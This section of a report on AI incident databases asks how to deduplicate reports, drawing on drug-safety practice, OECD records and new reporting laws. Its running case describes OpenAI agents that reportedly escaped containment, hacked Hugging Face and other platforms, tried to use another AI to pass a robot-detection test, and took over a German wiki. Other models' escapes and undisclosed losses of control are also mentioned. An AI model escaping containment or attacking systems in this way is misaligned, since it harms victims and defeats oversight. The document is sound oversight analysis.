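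The number of reports is a poor guide to how serious an incident was. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists a separate incident in which a research model from Anthropic scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised one real company's application. That incident has 16 reports, four more than the attack by 700 OpenAI agents. Another incident, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times, has three reports.

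Repeated coverage still adds evidence. One of the later articles on the break-in describes the agents trying to use another AI model to get past a robot-detection test. Keeping only the first report would have lost this detail, and treating each article as a new event would have mistaken this one for a report of a new attack. Linking the reports and counting them as one event, as drug databases do, avoids both errors.

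The OECD's monitor has at least eleven records of the break-in. The first, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dates from 20 July, when the attacker was still unknown. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) followed a day later. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), from 25 July, mentions the FBI's involvement. Of two records from 28 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms, and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds the customer of Modal Labs.

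Further developments led to six more records:

- 31 July: OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026)
- 6 August: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026)
- 19 August: OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026)
- 23 August: OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026)
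- 27 August: OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026)
- 6 September: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026)

The four-day window explains only part of this. Merging each record with every later one dated up to four days after it would still have left seven of the eleven. The other four splits were between records that fell within the window, including the two dated 28 July. All eleven summaries name Hugging Face, so they had the detail needed for a match, unlike some of those about Adam Raine. The duplicate search may have treated each new development as a new event, or the earlier records may not have been among the ten it retrieved.

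The records also differ on whether harm occurred. The monitor labels nine of them incidents and two hazards. According to the explanation for the 31 July record, there is "no indication of realized harm", but the record's own summary describes breaches at several companies. A filter that kept only incidents would remove the two hazard records because of their label, not because they are duplicates.

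Merging all eleven records would create a new error, because some also cover other events and only partly overlap with the break-in. The record of 23 August includes escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic, and the record of 6 September includes the takeover of a German programming site. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the takeover could well count as a separate incident because it has a different victim.

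Counting one victim per case, as drug safety does with patients, would not settle how to count AI incidents either. The attack on Hugging Face and four other platforms would become five cases. That would be reasonable for measuring how many organisations the agents harmed, but it would split up the evidence about a single failure at OpenAI.

### Reporting laws and case numbers

Few companies report their own AI incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents they studied. Manufacturers' legal duties are a major source of duplicates in drug safety, and similar duties for AI developers are now coming into force. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones:

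| Provision | Who must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | State authorities |

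Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 may have produced few reports so far.

One event could fall under several of these provisions. Suppose a medical system built on a general-purpose model fails and harms patients in three EU countries. The system's provider may have to notify the authorities in all three, and the model's developer may have to notify the AI Office. If the failure is serious enough for the two state laws, California and New York each receive a report too, which makes six in total, not counting news articles. Few events will meet every definition, because the state laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control.

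Reports of the same incident may also differ, even if one company writes them all. New York gives companies 72 hours to report, while California normally gives them 15 days. A company can learn a lot in between, as the early accounts of the Hugging Face attack show.

Some serious events will not legally have to be reported. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. However, a separate clause on models that deceive their developers could arguably apply.

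None of the four provisions requires all reports of an event to carry the same case number, or creates a common form for all the recipients. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU recipients have no duty to combine or publish the reports. The state laws do not require publication either, so outsiders will not be able to look for any duplicates.

The OECD has proposed a common set of fields. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 candidate criteria from four existing frameworks and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory:

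| Mandatory | Optional fields that would help with matching |
|---|---|
| Title | Date of first known occurrence |
| Description | Country |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Name and version of the system |
| Information about the submitter | Organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Supporting material | Number of people affected, deaths and other measures of harm |
| Severity | |
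| Type of harm | |

A complete report could therefore lack a date, a country, a system and a company, which are among the best details for recognising a duplicate. The mandatory supporting material partly makes up for this, since two reports that cite the same article are good candidates for a match. The 29 criteria do not include a shared case number, but the framework lets authorities make more fields mandatory, so they could fix much of this without a new international agreement.

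Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries to set out seven design choices, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. These choices affect how many duplicates arise. For instance, a system with one recipient avoids the copies that a company would otherwise send to several authorities.

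A case number like the one in E2B could link most of a company's own reports. It would work less well when two parties discover an event separately. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility. If both had filed reports, each could have created its own number, and someone would have had to link the two once the connection was clear. News articles would have no number unless journalists copied one from a public report.

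### Arguments for and against borrowing

The best argument for adopting drug-safety practice now is that most AI reporting systems are still new. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning them later would be costly and inefficient. AI regulators could agree on a shared case number before they have any old records to convert.

CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which summarises a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. The report recommends standard categories, mandatory reporting by companies and voluntary reporting by everyone else. Standard categories would make matching easier, but database designers would still have to decide whether to count events, systems or victims.

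The most fundamental objection is the uncertainty about what to count as one case. Drug safety's rule of one patient per case could turn one AI scandal into thousands of nearly identical records. A better approach is to keep one record per event and store the number of victims in a separate field, so that analysts can count either. The OECD's framework already has an optional field for this. Such a field would help little with harms to public debate or democracy, which may have no identifiable victims, or with general warnings about future risks.

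The small number of AI incident reports is a good reason not to adopt every drug safety method. Disproportionality analysis needs large collections of comparable reports with coded products and harms, which AI databases mostly lack. A regulator that receives 100 reports a year from frontier developers doesn't need vigiMatch either. Those reports form only 4,950 pairs, and a clerk who sorted the reports by company and date would have to compare very few pairs directly. The clerk would still benefit from a shared case number and a way to undo links between reports.

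Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Reports may reveal security flaws or trade secrets, and companies will want to limit who sees them. Shared case numbers could help, because two regulators could compare lists of them without exchanging the reports. But even how many incidents a company has had can be sensitive. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Shared case numbers would make such gaps easier for regulators to spot, which would benefit the public but give companies a reason to resist them.

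Checking AI incident records for duplicates would need only a small staff. The OECD's monitor detects about 30 incidents and hazards a day, according to its methodology. If an editor spent ten minutes checking each one, the work would take about 35 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job. Keeping links reversible would take less work than this, while reconstructing old incidents and searching in many languages would take much more.

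One could also object that duplicates are the wrong problem to fund. If the complaint is right, about two thirds of OpenAI's losses of control were missing from the public record, and no matching algorithm could have found them. Finding unreported incidents probably matters more than linking reported ones for estimating how much harm AI causes, although both matter for measuring trends.

Better reporting would also make duplicates more common. Under the hybrid system CSET describes, a company, an affected user and a newspaper could all report the same failure. The company's report might carry a case number, but the user and the newspaper often couldn't know it, so someone would still have to compare what the three reports describe.
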